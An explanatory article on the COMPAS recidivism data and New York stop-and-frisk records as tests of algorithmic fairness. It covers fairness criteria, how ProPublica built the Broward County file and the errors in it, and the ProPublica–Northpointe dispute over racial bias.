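# The COMPAS and New York stop-and-frisk datasets as tests of algorithmic fairness

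## What are the two datasets, and how is a classifier tested for fairness?

The COMPAS and stop-and-frisk datasets are public records from American criminal justice. Researchers use them to test whether a predictive algorithm or an official treats racial groups fairly. The first covers people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program rated in 2013 and 2014 for their risk of committing another crime. The second consists of reports that New York City police officers filed after stopping pedestrians. Neither agency kept its records for fairness research, and outsiders had to get both sets released.

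### Defendants in Florida, pedestrians in New York

Most defendants entering the Broward County jail in those years answered a questionnaire, and a program named COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now Equivant), is a risk assessment instrument, which estimates the chance that a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. According to ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that obtained the records, the scores are based on 137 questions, answered by the defendant or from the criminal record. Race is not one of the questions, and Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated the scores. The county used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

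In 2014 Eric Holder, then U.S. Attorney General, warned that such scores might be adding bias to the courts and asked the U.S. Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so ProPublica carried out its own study. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its reporters chose Broward County because it was a large jurisdiction using COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a records request. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) then reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, and ProPublica put its data online. Scholars had lacked such data. Sarah Desmarais, who had examined 19 risk instruments, could find no substantial set of American studies of racial bias in the scores, and told the reporters, "The data do not exist." According to *ProPublica's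 COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the investigation helped propel research on algorithmic fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to 2021 and found the COMPAS data in 81 of them. Only Adult, an extract from a US census survey, appeared more often.

The New York records come from a police practice called Stop, Question and Frisk (SQF). Under a 1968 Supreme Court decision, *Terry v. Ohio*, an officer may briefly detain a person on "reasonable suspicion" of criminal activity, a lower standard than the probable cause required for an arrest. To frisk the person by patting down their outer clothing, the officer must also reasonably suspect that they are armed and dangerous. In *Floyd et al v The City of New York et al* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York counted 4.4 million stops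 between January 2004 and June 2012, and ruled that the city had violated the constitutional rights of the people its officers stopped. Stops peaked at 685,724 in 2011 and had fallen to 25,386 by 2024, according to NYCLU's *Stop-and-Frisk Data*. The practice continues under a court-appointed monitor, who in 2026 was still reporting unconstitutional stops by specialized units (Lane, 2026, *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*).

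Officers must file a form after each stop, and the police department (NYPD) at first shared the resulting database with only a few chosen recipients. It gave a copy to the RAND Corporation, a research institute it had hired to study the stops, but refused one to the City Council. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked for the database in July 2007 and sued in November. The NYCLU says a state judge ordered the release in May 2008, without the names and addresses of the people stopped, and the city dropped its appeal that October. A federal court had meanwhile ordered the department to give all its stop data from 1998 onward to the lawyers in the *Floyd* case, who were free to publish it (Center for Constitutional Rights, 2008). The department now posts yearly files on its website.

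The stop-and-frisk data appeals to researchers partly because it is large and partly because a frisk can be checked against its stated purpose. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) studies frisks in particular because they are supposed to protect officers by recovering weapons, and the form records whether a weapon was found.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

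A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person and returns one of two answers, such as "high risk" or "low risk". Many classifiers first compute a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of the outcome, and then compare it with a threshold, the cut-off between the two answers. ProPublica set the threshold for COMPAS between 4 and 5, so everyone rated medium or high risk counted as flagged. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that some critics found this too low and would have flagged only scores above 7. Changing the threshold produces a different classifier from the same score, so a finding about fairness at one threshold may not hold at another.

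The label is the recorded outcome that the classifier should predict. For the Broward defendants, it is usually whether the person was arrested again within two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. For the New York stops, it is usually whether police found a weapon.

A protected attribute is a characteristic used to divide people into groups so that a classifier's results can be compared between them. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin and age as the grounds on which US law generally prohibits discrimination in fields such as employment and housing. An auditor needs to know each person's protected attribute even if the classifier does not use it. COMPAS does not ask about race, so ProPublica could compare Black and white defendants only because the sheriff's office had recorded their race.

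Suppose now that a tool scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and that court records two years later show who has a new arrest. All the numbers here are invented. A confusion matrix sorts people by what the tool predicted and what happened:

| | A, flagged | A, not flagged | B, flagged | B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 400 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| No new arrest | 100 | 400 | 200 | 400 |

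A person the tool flags is a true positive if they are arrested again and a false positive if they are not. A person it does not flag is a false negative if they are arrested again and a true negative if they are not. Angwin and colleagues opened their article with one error of each type. An 18-year-old Black woman arrested over a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 but had no new charges two years later, so she was a false positive. A white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 after a shoplifting arrest and later broke into a warehouse, so he was a false negative.

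Four quantities follow from the matrix.

| Quantity | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | new arrests ÷ everyone | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all without a new arrest | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 200 ÷ 600 = 33% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ all with a new arrest | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 100 ÷ 400 = 25% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives ÷ all flagged | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% |

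The base rate describes the group and involves no prediction. The other three measures have different denominators, and much of the argument over COMPAS is about this difference. The false positive rate is the share of people who were not later arrested that the tool had flagged. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who were later arrested. It starts from the prediction, which a judge has when making a decision, rather than the outcome, which the judge doesn't yet know. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call errors measured from the true outcome "procedure error" and errors measured from the prediction "use error".

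### Four criteria of fairness

Each criterion below requires some quantity to be equal across groups. In the formulas, P(x | y) is the share of people with property y who also have property x.

Statistical parity looks only at the predictions:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

One criterion requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. The tool in the invented table meets it, flagging 500 of 1,000 people in each. Chouldechova considers this criterion suitable for hiring or admissions, where a law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The table suggests why. Group B has fewer new arrests than group A, so when the tool flags as many people from B, it flags more who would not have been arrested again.

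Error-rate balance, which also goes by the name of equalized odds, brings in the outcome and consists of two equations:

P(flagged | no new arrest, A) = P(flagged | no new arrest, B)

P(not flagged | new arrest, A) = P(not flagged | new arrest, B)

People who have the same outcome should face the same chance of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. The example fails this test for both kinds of mistake, with false positive rates of 20% and 33% and false negative rates of 20% and 25%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, state a version that needs no threshold. Among people with the outcome, both groups should have the same average score, and the same should hold among people without it.

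Predictive parity swaps the two sides of the bar:

P(new arrest | flagged, A) = P(new arrest | flagged, B)

One fairness criterion requires that flagged people be equally likely to have a new arrest in both groups. The classifier here fails it, since 80% of flagged people in A have a new arrest and only 60% in B. Northpointe defended COMPAS on this criterion, while ProPublica complained about error rates.

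Calibration within groups makes a demand on the score itself, before anyone has chosen a threshold:

P(new arrest | score s, A) = P(new arrest | score s, B) = s, for every score s

In each group, 40% of the people who receive a score of 40% are later rearrested. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this condition on the grounds that if a score of 40% meant a higher risk in one group than in the other, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Chouldechova's weaker definition drops the final "= s" and requires only that people with the same score be rearrested at the same rate in both groups. The weaker definition is the natural one to check for COMPAS, because a score of 7 on its ten-point scale does not mean that seven in ten people with that score will reoffend.

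Calibration and predictive parity sound nearly alike, and it helps to see them come apart. Suppose the tool in the example gives out only three scores and flags everyone at 40% or above. The same 2,000 people then look like this:

| Score | A, people | A, new arrests | B, people | B, new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 200 | 180 |

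Every row is accurate for both groups, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Predictive parity still fails because the flag covers two scores, and the groups have different proportions of each. Most flagged people in A scored 90%, while most in B scored 40%. Changing the threshold changes the positive predictive value, even though the score stays the same. If the tool flags only people who scored 90%, the value is 90% in both groups. If it flags everyone, the value falls to the base rates, which are 50% in A and 40% in B.

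A tool can also satisfy predictive parity without being calibrated in both groups. Suppose it flags 500 people in each group, and 300 of them in each are rearrested. It satisfies predictive parity at 60%. Now suppose everyone it flags has a score of either 40% or 90%. In group B, people are rearrested at the rates their scores predict, but in group A, people with either score are rearrested at a rate of 60%. A judge who saw the scores would be misled about everyone flagged in group A, while one who saw only the flags would notice nothing wrong.

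A classifier can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and their two balance conditions can all hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

### Auditing a score and auditing officers

The Broward data suit this kind of test well. COMPAS produced a score, and court records from the next two years supplied the label, so ProPublica could fill in all four cells of the matrix for each racial group. The comparison evaluates the output of a product that the county was using.

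New York's records contain officers' decisions about whom to stop and whom to frisk, rather than scores. One can treat the frisk as a classifier, with a weapon as the label, but the records mostly don't show whether people who weren't frisked had weapons. The *Floyd* court reported that 1.5% of 2.3 million frisks turned up a weapon. That figure is a positive predictive value, usually called a hit rate in policing. A false positive rate would require a count of all the unarmed people officers stopped, including those they did not frisk, and a false negative rate would require a count of the armed people they let go without a frisk. The forms don't reliably provide either count, so auditors of the police have had to find other methods. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017), for instance, uses 2.7 million stops to estimate how much suspicion officers required before stopping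 or frisking people of each race.

Machine-learning researchers later used the same forms to train models. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) uses 621,696 stops for suspected weapon possession to train models that predict, from 29 items on the form, whether the person had a weapon. A fairness test of such a model evaluates a tool that researchers built and that no officer consulted at the time of the stops. Other work trains a model to judge the officers. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) trains its model on people whom officers frisked, because the record shows whether they had a weapon, and then uses the model's risk estimates to assess the officers' decisions to frisk.

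Researchers have also reused the Florida records in this way. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) trains short chains of if-then rules on both datasets, predicting rearrest within two years from the Florida records and weapons from the New York ones. In experiments like these, researchers train their own models to predict rearrest from the defendants' histories, so an unfair result is evidence against their model and not Northpointe's.

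## What does the COMPAS file contain, and how was it built?

Most studies of the Broward County defendants, whether they audit Northpointe's score or train a new model, start from compas-scores-two-years.csv (the two-year file), a table with one row for each of 7,214 defendants. ProPublica assembled the table from the records of three agencies, and several choices it made in doing so affect the results that anyone using the file will get.

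### Joining the scores to criminal records

The Broward County Sheriff's Office supplied the COMPAS scores, along with jail records from January 2013 to April 2016. ProPublica then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records up to 1 April 2016 from the county clerk's website, and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections. It matched scores to criminal records by first name, last name and date of birth. Researchers at Florida State University had used the same technique when they tested COMPAS in the county in 2010.

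A misspelled name or a wrong birth date can cause this kind of match to fail. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15 of them (3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points). At that rate, about 270 people in the two-year file have a score paired with the wrong criminal record, with a margin of error from 140 to 400. ProPublica did not break the errors down by race, so we can't tell from the published rate whether they distort comparisons between groups.

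ProPublica also had to match each score to the arrest that led to it. It accepted a case if the arrest or the charge fell within 30 days of the COMPAS assessment, and for 719 people it found no such case. Another 688 people had more than one screening date. ProPublica seems to have kept one date per person. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, instead treated every screening date as a separate observation when they rebuilt the data from the raw records.

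Some of the resulting histories look odd. Rudin and her co-authors list a defendant with 40 prior charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, who received the lowest possible score for violence. They could not tell whether such cases are errors or, if they are, whether they come from faulty data entry, a miscalculated score or something else. Histories can also be incomplete, because the criminal records cover only Broward County. Criminal Justice Datasheets, a project that documents such datasets, notes that the file misses earlier and later offences charged elsewhere. Someone who left Florida or died after the screening may look the same in the data as someone who did not reoffend.

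### The columns, and the questions that are missing

The file has 53 columns, and two column names appear twice. Researchers mostly use these:

| Column | What it records |
|---|---|
| age | Age in years, as of April 2016 |
| sex | 5,819 men and 1,395 women |
| race | One of six categories, as the sheriff's office recorded it |
| priors_count | Number of prior offences |
| c_charge_degree | Whether the current charge is a felony, a misdemeanor or an ordinary traffic offence |
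| days_b_screening_arrest | Days between the screening and the arrest |
| decile_score | The COMPAS score for general recidivism, from 1 to 10 |
| score_text | The same score as a category: low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10) |
| is_recid | Whether the person had a new offence at any time before the records end |
| two_year_recid | Whether the new offence came within two years |

The age column is slightly wrong because ProPublica calculated each person's age as of the date it collected the data, not the date of screening. A defendant screened in January 2013 was about three years younger at screening than the file indicates, so someone who was 23 can fall in the band for ages 25 to 45. This error matters for models that predict rearrest, since younger defendants reoffend more.

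The file contains 3,696 Black defendants, 2,454 white, 637 Hispanic, 32 Asian, 18 Native American and 377 marked "Other", according to *Predicting Crime*, an Elements of Data Science teaching notebook that replicates ProPublica's tables. Some of these groups are too small for stable error rates, which is one reason nearly all published comparisons are between Black and white defendants. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object in *It's COMPASlicated* that the categories treat Hispanic as a race when it is an ethnicity, so the file cannot show that a person is both Black and Hispanic. The standard loader in AIF360, a toolkit for fairness research, recodes race as "Caucasian" or "Not Caucasian" by default, so users who keep that setting are comparing white defendants with everyone else.

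Northpointe computes the decile score by ranking a person's raw score against a comparison population, so a 10 places someone in the top tenth of that population. The people in the file are not spread evenly across the deciles. 1,440 of them have a score of 1, twice as many as an even split would give, and only 383 have a 10.

What the file lacks is most of the questionnaire. COMPAS combines the answers into subscales, each a summary of several related items, and adds the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues went through Northpointe's documentation and counted how many items they could calculate from ProPublica's data, after adding probation records from the clerk's office:

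| Subscale | Items available | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence score |
| Vocational and educational | 0 of 12 | Both scores |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |

For the general score, which most studies use, that leaves 4 of 26 subscale items. The vocational items cover whether the defendant finished high school, what grades they usually got, whether they have a job, and how hard they find it to get work above the minimum wage. The substance-abuse items include whether they were using drugs when arrested and whether they have ever been in treatment. Since answers like these may well vary with age, race and income, a regression of the score on the available columns can attribute the effect of a missing answer to one of those columns. Rudin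 and her co-authors raise this objection to several attempts to explain the score, including ProPublica's. The problem matters much less for measuring how often the score was right, which requires only the score and the outcome.

### What counted as recidivism

Northpointe defined recidivism in a 2009 validation study as a "finger-printable arrest" with a charge and a filing under a national crime-reporting code. ProPublica interpreted this as a criminal offence that led to a jail booking and came after the one for which the person was scored. It excluded traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, and new charges for crimes committed before the screening, because those charges would have counted old conduct as a failure of prediction. For violent recidivism, it used the FBI's list of murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

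Arrests for missing a court hearing did not count as recidivism either. That is reasonable for a recidivism score, but the risk of missing court is a central concern in decisions about release before trial. COMPAS produces a separate score for it, "Risk of Failure to Appear", which ProPublica obtained but did not analyse. The label in the file records new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of offending, and it covers only part of what a pretrial judge has to weigh.

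ProPublica based the two-year period on Northpointe's guide and on a Sentencing Commission study of 25,000 federal prisoners, in which most of those who reoffended did so within two years of release.

The follow-up period starts on the day of the screening, and Criminal Justice Datasheets objects that defendants who are then jailed have less opportunity to reoffend. ProPublica had partly addressed this by subtracting time in jail or prison and by keeping people without a new offence only if they had spent two full years out of custody. It applied no equivalent check to recidivists, a few of whom reoffended while still in custody. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein put these at under 2% of recidivists and estimated that dropping them would lower the overall recidivism rate by less than one percentage point.

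Rudin and colleagues defined recidivism differently, as any charge within two years of the screening, whether or not it led to a jail booking, excluding only very minor offences. They used charges because the arrest records do not give the statute, which they needed to identify violent crimes. When they repeated ProPublica's main regression on their own version of the data, they had 5,759 observations, compared with ProPublica's 6,172.

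### From 18,610 people to 6,172

Papers that use the Florida data report several different sample sizes, depending on where in the following sequence they start.

| Stage | People left | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | 18,610 | |
| Scored before trial | 11,757 | 6,853 scored at parole, probation or another stage |
| After a gap in the ID numbers | 11,001 | 756, for no known reason |
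| With a matching criminal case | 10,331 | 670 with no case near the screening date |
| Two-year file | 7,214 | 3,115 without a new offence and without two years outside custody, and 2 without a score category |
| Regression sample | 6,172 | 1,042, nearly all because the arrest and the screening were too far apart |

The first cut follows from ProPublica's interest in pretrial release. The next one is a puzzle. The 11,757 pretrial defendants have ID numbers from 1 to 11,757, and everyone from 11,002 upwards is absent from the files ProPublica built for its recidivism analysis. The numbers do not follow the order of screening, and many of the missing people were screened early enough to have two years of follow-up, so the two-year requirement cannot be the reason. (Barenstein, who noticed the gap, gives 719 as the number of people without a matching case. Forty-nine of them were already in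 the missing block, which is why the table shows 670.)

ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, the public repository for the investigation, contains a database of the raw records and the notebook with the statistical analysis. According to Rudin and her co-authors, the code that turned the raw records into one row per person is not public, so outsiders cannot find the step at which 756 people, 6% of the pretrial defendants, went missing. If the ID numbers are arbitrary, losing the last block would do little harm beyond shrinking the sample, but nobody has shown that they are. Later researchers have used data with the same gap. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes the COMPAS data as covering 11,001 individuals, exactly the number that remains without the missing block.

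The last row of the table concerns data quality. Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, which reproduces ProPublica's code, lists four filters. They remove people whose arrest was more than 30 days before or after the screening, people with no matching case, people facing only ordinary traffic charges, and people with no score category. Earlier steps had already removed everyone without a case or a category, and only two people had traffic charges, so the 30-day rule accounts for almost all the removals at this step. The rule is there because when the two dates are far apart, ProPublica has probably linked the score to the wrong offence.

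ProPublica applied these filters for its regressions, which need details of the current charge, but used all 7,214 people for its tables of false positives and false negatives. Anyone comparing error rates across papers should check which sample each paper used, though the difference is small in practice. The filters remove 14% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants, and the share of recidivists rises from 45.1% to 45.5%. Fabris and colleagues call the 6,172-row version the result of "standard" preprocessing, and AIF360 applies the same filters by default.

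ProPublica also released a file for violent offences. It has only 4,743 people, whereas ProPublica calculated its published error rates for violent recidivism from 6,454. The file is smaller because it leaves out everyone whose new offence was non-violent, even though they should have been counted as not having reoffended violently.

### The 998 recidivists who should not be in the file

The most serious fault arose when ProPublica cut the dataset from 10,331 people to 7,214. Its criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so only people screened by 1 April 2014 could be followed for two years. ProPublica applied this cutoff to people without a new offence but kept recidivists who were screened after it.

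Suppose two defendants were screened on the same day in October 2014. One is arrested for a new offence in January 2015 and stays in the file. The other has no new arrest by April 2016 but is dropped because that is only eighteen months of follow-up. The rule has this effect across the last nine months of screenings, so the file contains only recidivists from that period.

Barenstein discovered this by plotting people by screening date, which apparently no one else had done in three years of heavy use. Among people screened in each quarter from January 2013 to March 2014, between 35% and 38% reoffended within two years. In the file, the rate is 99.1% for the next quarter and 100% for the last two quarters of 2014. There are 998 recidivists with screening dates after the cutoff. Removing them reduces the file from 7,214 people to 6,216, the number of two-year recidivists from 3,251 to 2,253,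 and the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

He checked the result with a survival analysis, a method that uses each person's record for as long as it lasts and so needs no cutoff. It gives a two-year recidivism rate of 34% for the 10,331 people from whom ProPublica drew the file, 46% for the original two-year file and 37% for the corrected one. He also tried an earlier cutoff, in January 2014, to allow for time that people spent in custody. This gave 36.3%, almost the same as his main figure. It is unclear whether ProPublica made a coding mistake or misjudged what the sample should be, but there is little doubt about the size of the error.

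Its effect on the measures of fairness is uneven. These are the figures for the two groups that ProPublica compared, with medium and high scores both counted as flagged:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
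| False negative rate | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 0.638 | 0.624 | 0.670 | 0.689 |

(Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who have no new arrest, and accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out right.)

The correction cannot change the false positive rate, because that rate is calculated only among people without a new arrest, and all 998 of the extra people had one. In both versions of the data, COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had none.

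Removing the 998 recidivists screened after the cutoff changes the false negative rate little, even though recidivists are its denominator. Of those removed, 38% had low scores, against 37% of the recidivists screened earlier. Among white defendants the difference is slightly larger, 46% against 49%, so their false negative rate rises by about one point.

Positive predictive value has to fall because the correction removes flagged people who reoffended but keeps all the false positives. Among flagged Black defendants, the original file has 1,369 recidivists and 805 others, for a positive predictive value of 63%. The corrected file has 969 recidivists and the same 805 others, which lowers the value to 55%. For white defendants, 505 recidivists and 349 others become 330 and 349, and the value drops from 59% to 49%. In the corrected data, a white defendant with a medium or high score was therefore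 slightly more likely than not to avoid a new arrest. Negative predictive value rises because the correction removes recidivists whom COMPAS had rated low but none of the non-recidivists it had rated low.

ProPublica's central comparison, the gap between Black and white error rates, therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence relied on the other kind of measure, which the correction changes somewhat. The gap in positive predictive value widens from about four percentage points to six, and the gap in accuracy from three points to more than six. Northpointe had used ProPublica's file for its rebuttal without noticing the problem.

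Barenstein thought the error might have limited practical importance, and he saw no reason to think Northpointe had made a similar mistake when it developed COMPAS. When he redrew graphs from Chouldechova's paper and others with the corrected data, the rates fell but the patterns across groups stayed much the same. The error is therefore less of a concern for work that compares groups than for work that needs the level of risk to be right. A model trained on the original file will overestimate the probability of rearrest by about nine percentage points on average. If it flags everyone whose estimated risk is above one half, it will flag some people it would not have flagged if it had been trained on the corrected data. In Barenstein's graphs, recidivists begin to outnumber other defendants at a COMPAS score of just over 5 in the original file and almost 7 in the corrected one.

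### Follow-up after the case has closed

Even with the 998 removed, the two-year period is open to question. Bao and colleagues argue that it is wrong in principle for a pretrial assessment, because a judge who releases a defendant before trial is concerned with what happens until the case ends. A later arrest belongs to a new case with a new assessment. ProPublica followed everyone for two years regardless, so some of the people it counted as recidivists may have had no new arrest before their original case ended.

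Northpointe advertised a two-year prediction, so it seems fair that ProPublica tested the score over that period. But the resulting label is too broad for testing the county's decisions about release. A shorter follow-up would presumably produce lower base rates and lower positive predictive values.

Judges may have been more likely to detain people with high scores, which would make those people less likely to have two years outside custody in which to be observed. Bao and her co-authors warn that this could narrow the range of scores in the file and distort estimates of how well COMPAS predicts, although they found it hard to determine exactly how ProPublica had treated detainees.

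Some researchers avoid the two-year file. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) goes back to ProPublica's wider data and follows 8,690 defendants from release until a new arrest or the end of the records. Of these, 2,410 were rearrested. The other 6,280 are censored, meaning that the records stop before any new arrest appears. The analysis uses the time each of them was observed and assumes nothing about what came later. The possible follow-up has a median of 27 months and a maximum of 39. This design needs no two-year cutoff and measures time from when a defendant is free to reoffend, but it still counts arrests that come after the original case has closed.

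## Was the COMPAS score biased against Black defendants?

ProPublica's evidence for bias was a count of the score's errors by race and a regression that compared defendants with similar records. Northpointe and a separate group of criminologists each responded with their own tests on the same data. Later researchers tried to work out what part race plays in the scores, directly or indirectly.

### ProPublica's count of errors

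The counting method came from a 2006 study of a different risk score. Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had looked at 532 men in a work-release programme and found that the score wrongly rated 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white residents. ProPublica drew up the same kind of table for Broward County, treating anyone with a medium or high score as flagged:

| | Black, not flagged | Black, flagged | White, not flagged | White, flagged |
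|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest in two years | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest in two years | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 47.7%, compared with 28.0% for Black defendants.

The gap remains when medium scores no longer count as flags. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew from about two to about three. The separate score for violent recidivism had a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 38% and 63%.

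The same table shows that flagged defendants had new arrests at similar rates, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Northpointe later based its defence on this similarity. ProPublica reported these figures too, and described the score as correct at roughly the same rate for both groups but wrong in very different ways.

### The regression and the 45% claim

Black and white defendants in Broward County differed in age and criminal record, so a gap in their scores could come from those differences. To allow for this, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. The outcome here was a medium or high score. Leaving out the terms for smaller racial groups, the fitted equation is:

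ln(odds of a medium or high score) = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 0.269 × number of priors + 1.308 × under 25 − 1.356 × over 45 + 0.221 × female − 0.311 × misdemeanor + 0.686 × new arrest within two years

Every term except the number of priors is either 0 or 1. When every term is 0, the equation describes a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and is not arrested again. His probability of a medium or high score is 17.9%. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, it is 25.9%. That is 1.45 times as high, which matches ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

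The figure therefore applies to one type of defendant. If both men have five prior offences, the probabilities are 45.5% and 57.4%, so the Black defendant is 26% more likely to get a higher score. The coefficient of 0.477 is the same in both comparisons, but its effect on the ratio shrinks as the starting probability rises. ProPublica's other published figure, 77% for the violence score, came from the smaller file that wrongly omits people whose new offence was non-violent.

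The last term in the equation is unusual because a new arrest happens after COMPAS produces the score and can't have influenced it. ProPublica included it to show that Black defendants' higher rate of rearrest did not explain their higher scores. The regression therefore refines the error count by comparing people who had the same outcome and also the same age band, sex, type of charge and number of priors. The regression doesn't show that COMPAS uses race or a substitute for it.

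Controlling for rearrest also does not remove differences in risk. Two defendants may both avoid a new arrest even though one had a 60% chance of it and the other 30%. The regression treats their outcomes as identical, but an accurate score would rate the first higher. If a larger share of Black defendants had a high chance of arrest for reasons the other controls miss, the race coefficient would be positive even for an accurate score.

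### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a 37-page response in July 2016. The company's own summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, says that ProPublica used statistics that ignored the different base rates of recidivism, and that a correct analysis of the same data did not support the claim of racial bias. The company proposed two tests of its own, which it called accuracy equity and predictive parity.

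Accuracy equity compares how well the score ranks people within each group. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, counting a tie as half. Suppose three people with new arrests scored 8, 6 and 3, and two people without scored 5 and 2. The person with the new arrest has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. The AUC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect score.

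There was little dispute over this test. ProPublica had calculated a related measure, concordance, which also accounts for how long each person went without an arrest, and found 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. It added that both figures were below the 70% that Northpointe had described in its own study as typical of satisfactory accuracy.

But equal AUCs are weak evidence of fairness between groups, because each AUC compares defendants only with others of the same race. Suppose COMPAS added three points to every Black defendant's score, and the scale extended far enough to fit the higher scores. The ranking of Black defendants would stay the same, and so would their AUC, but a judge who applied the same threshold to everyone would flag far more of them. A test for that kind of bias has to compare what a given score means in the two groups.

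Predictive parity comes closer to doing so. Northpointe pointed out that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. It argued that false positive rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", because an official reading a score doesn't yet know the outcome. *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton, 2019), an independent review of the dispute, observes that this choice of measure also suited the company. The racial gaps are four percentage points in positive predictive value and six in negative predictive value, against about twenty in each of the error rates. Northpointe's commercial interest in the smaller numbers doesn't make them wrong, and ProPublica had published them first.

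When two groups have different base rates, their error rates can differ widely even if the estimates of risk contain no mistakes. Northpointe made this argument when it called the gap in COMPAS's error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules". For example, suppose 1,000 people each have a 60% chance of a new arrest and another 1,000 each have a 30% chance. A tool that estimates everyone's risk exactly and flags those above 50% will flag the whole first group and nobody in the second. About 400 people in the first group will have no new arrest, and all of them will be false positives, compared with none of the 700 or so in the second group who have no new arrest. Real groups overlap much more than this.

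ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied that the reporters had neglected base rates and said they had accounted for the difference statistically. Their regression did control for rearrest. But as the case of the two defendants with 60% and 30% risks shows, controlling for whether a person was rearrested doesn't control for how likely that was, so the regression answers Northpointe only in part.

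### Does a given score mean the same thing for both groups?

In September 2016 three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a separate reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in the journal *Federal Probation*. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS or endorsing risk scores at sentencing, but they objected that ProPublica had ignored the established method for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests. Under that method, a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. A difference in average scores is not a sign of bias if the groups' outcomes differ correspondingly. Lowenkamp and Jennifer Skeem had already applied the method to a federal risk tool, using data on 34,000 offenders.

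The three kept only the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's filtered sample, 5,278 people, and found similar AUCs of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. They then compared rearrest at each level of risk:

| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

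To make the comparison more exact, Flores and colleagues used regressions that predict rearrest from the score, whereas ProPublica's predicted the score. Without the COMPAS score in the model, a Black defendant's odds of rearrest were 1.45 times those of a white defendant of the same age and sex. Adding the score reduced the ratio to 1.09, too close to 1 to count as a difference. They also tested whether each extra point on the scale raised the odds by a different amount for the two groups, and found that it multiplied the odds by about 1.30 for both.

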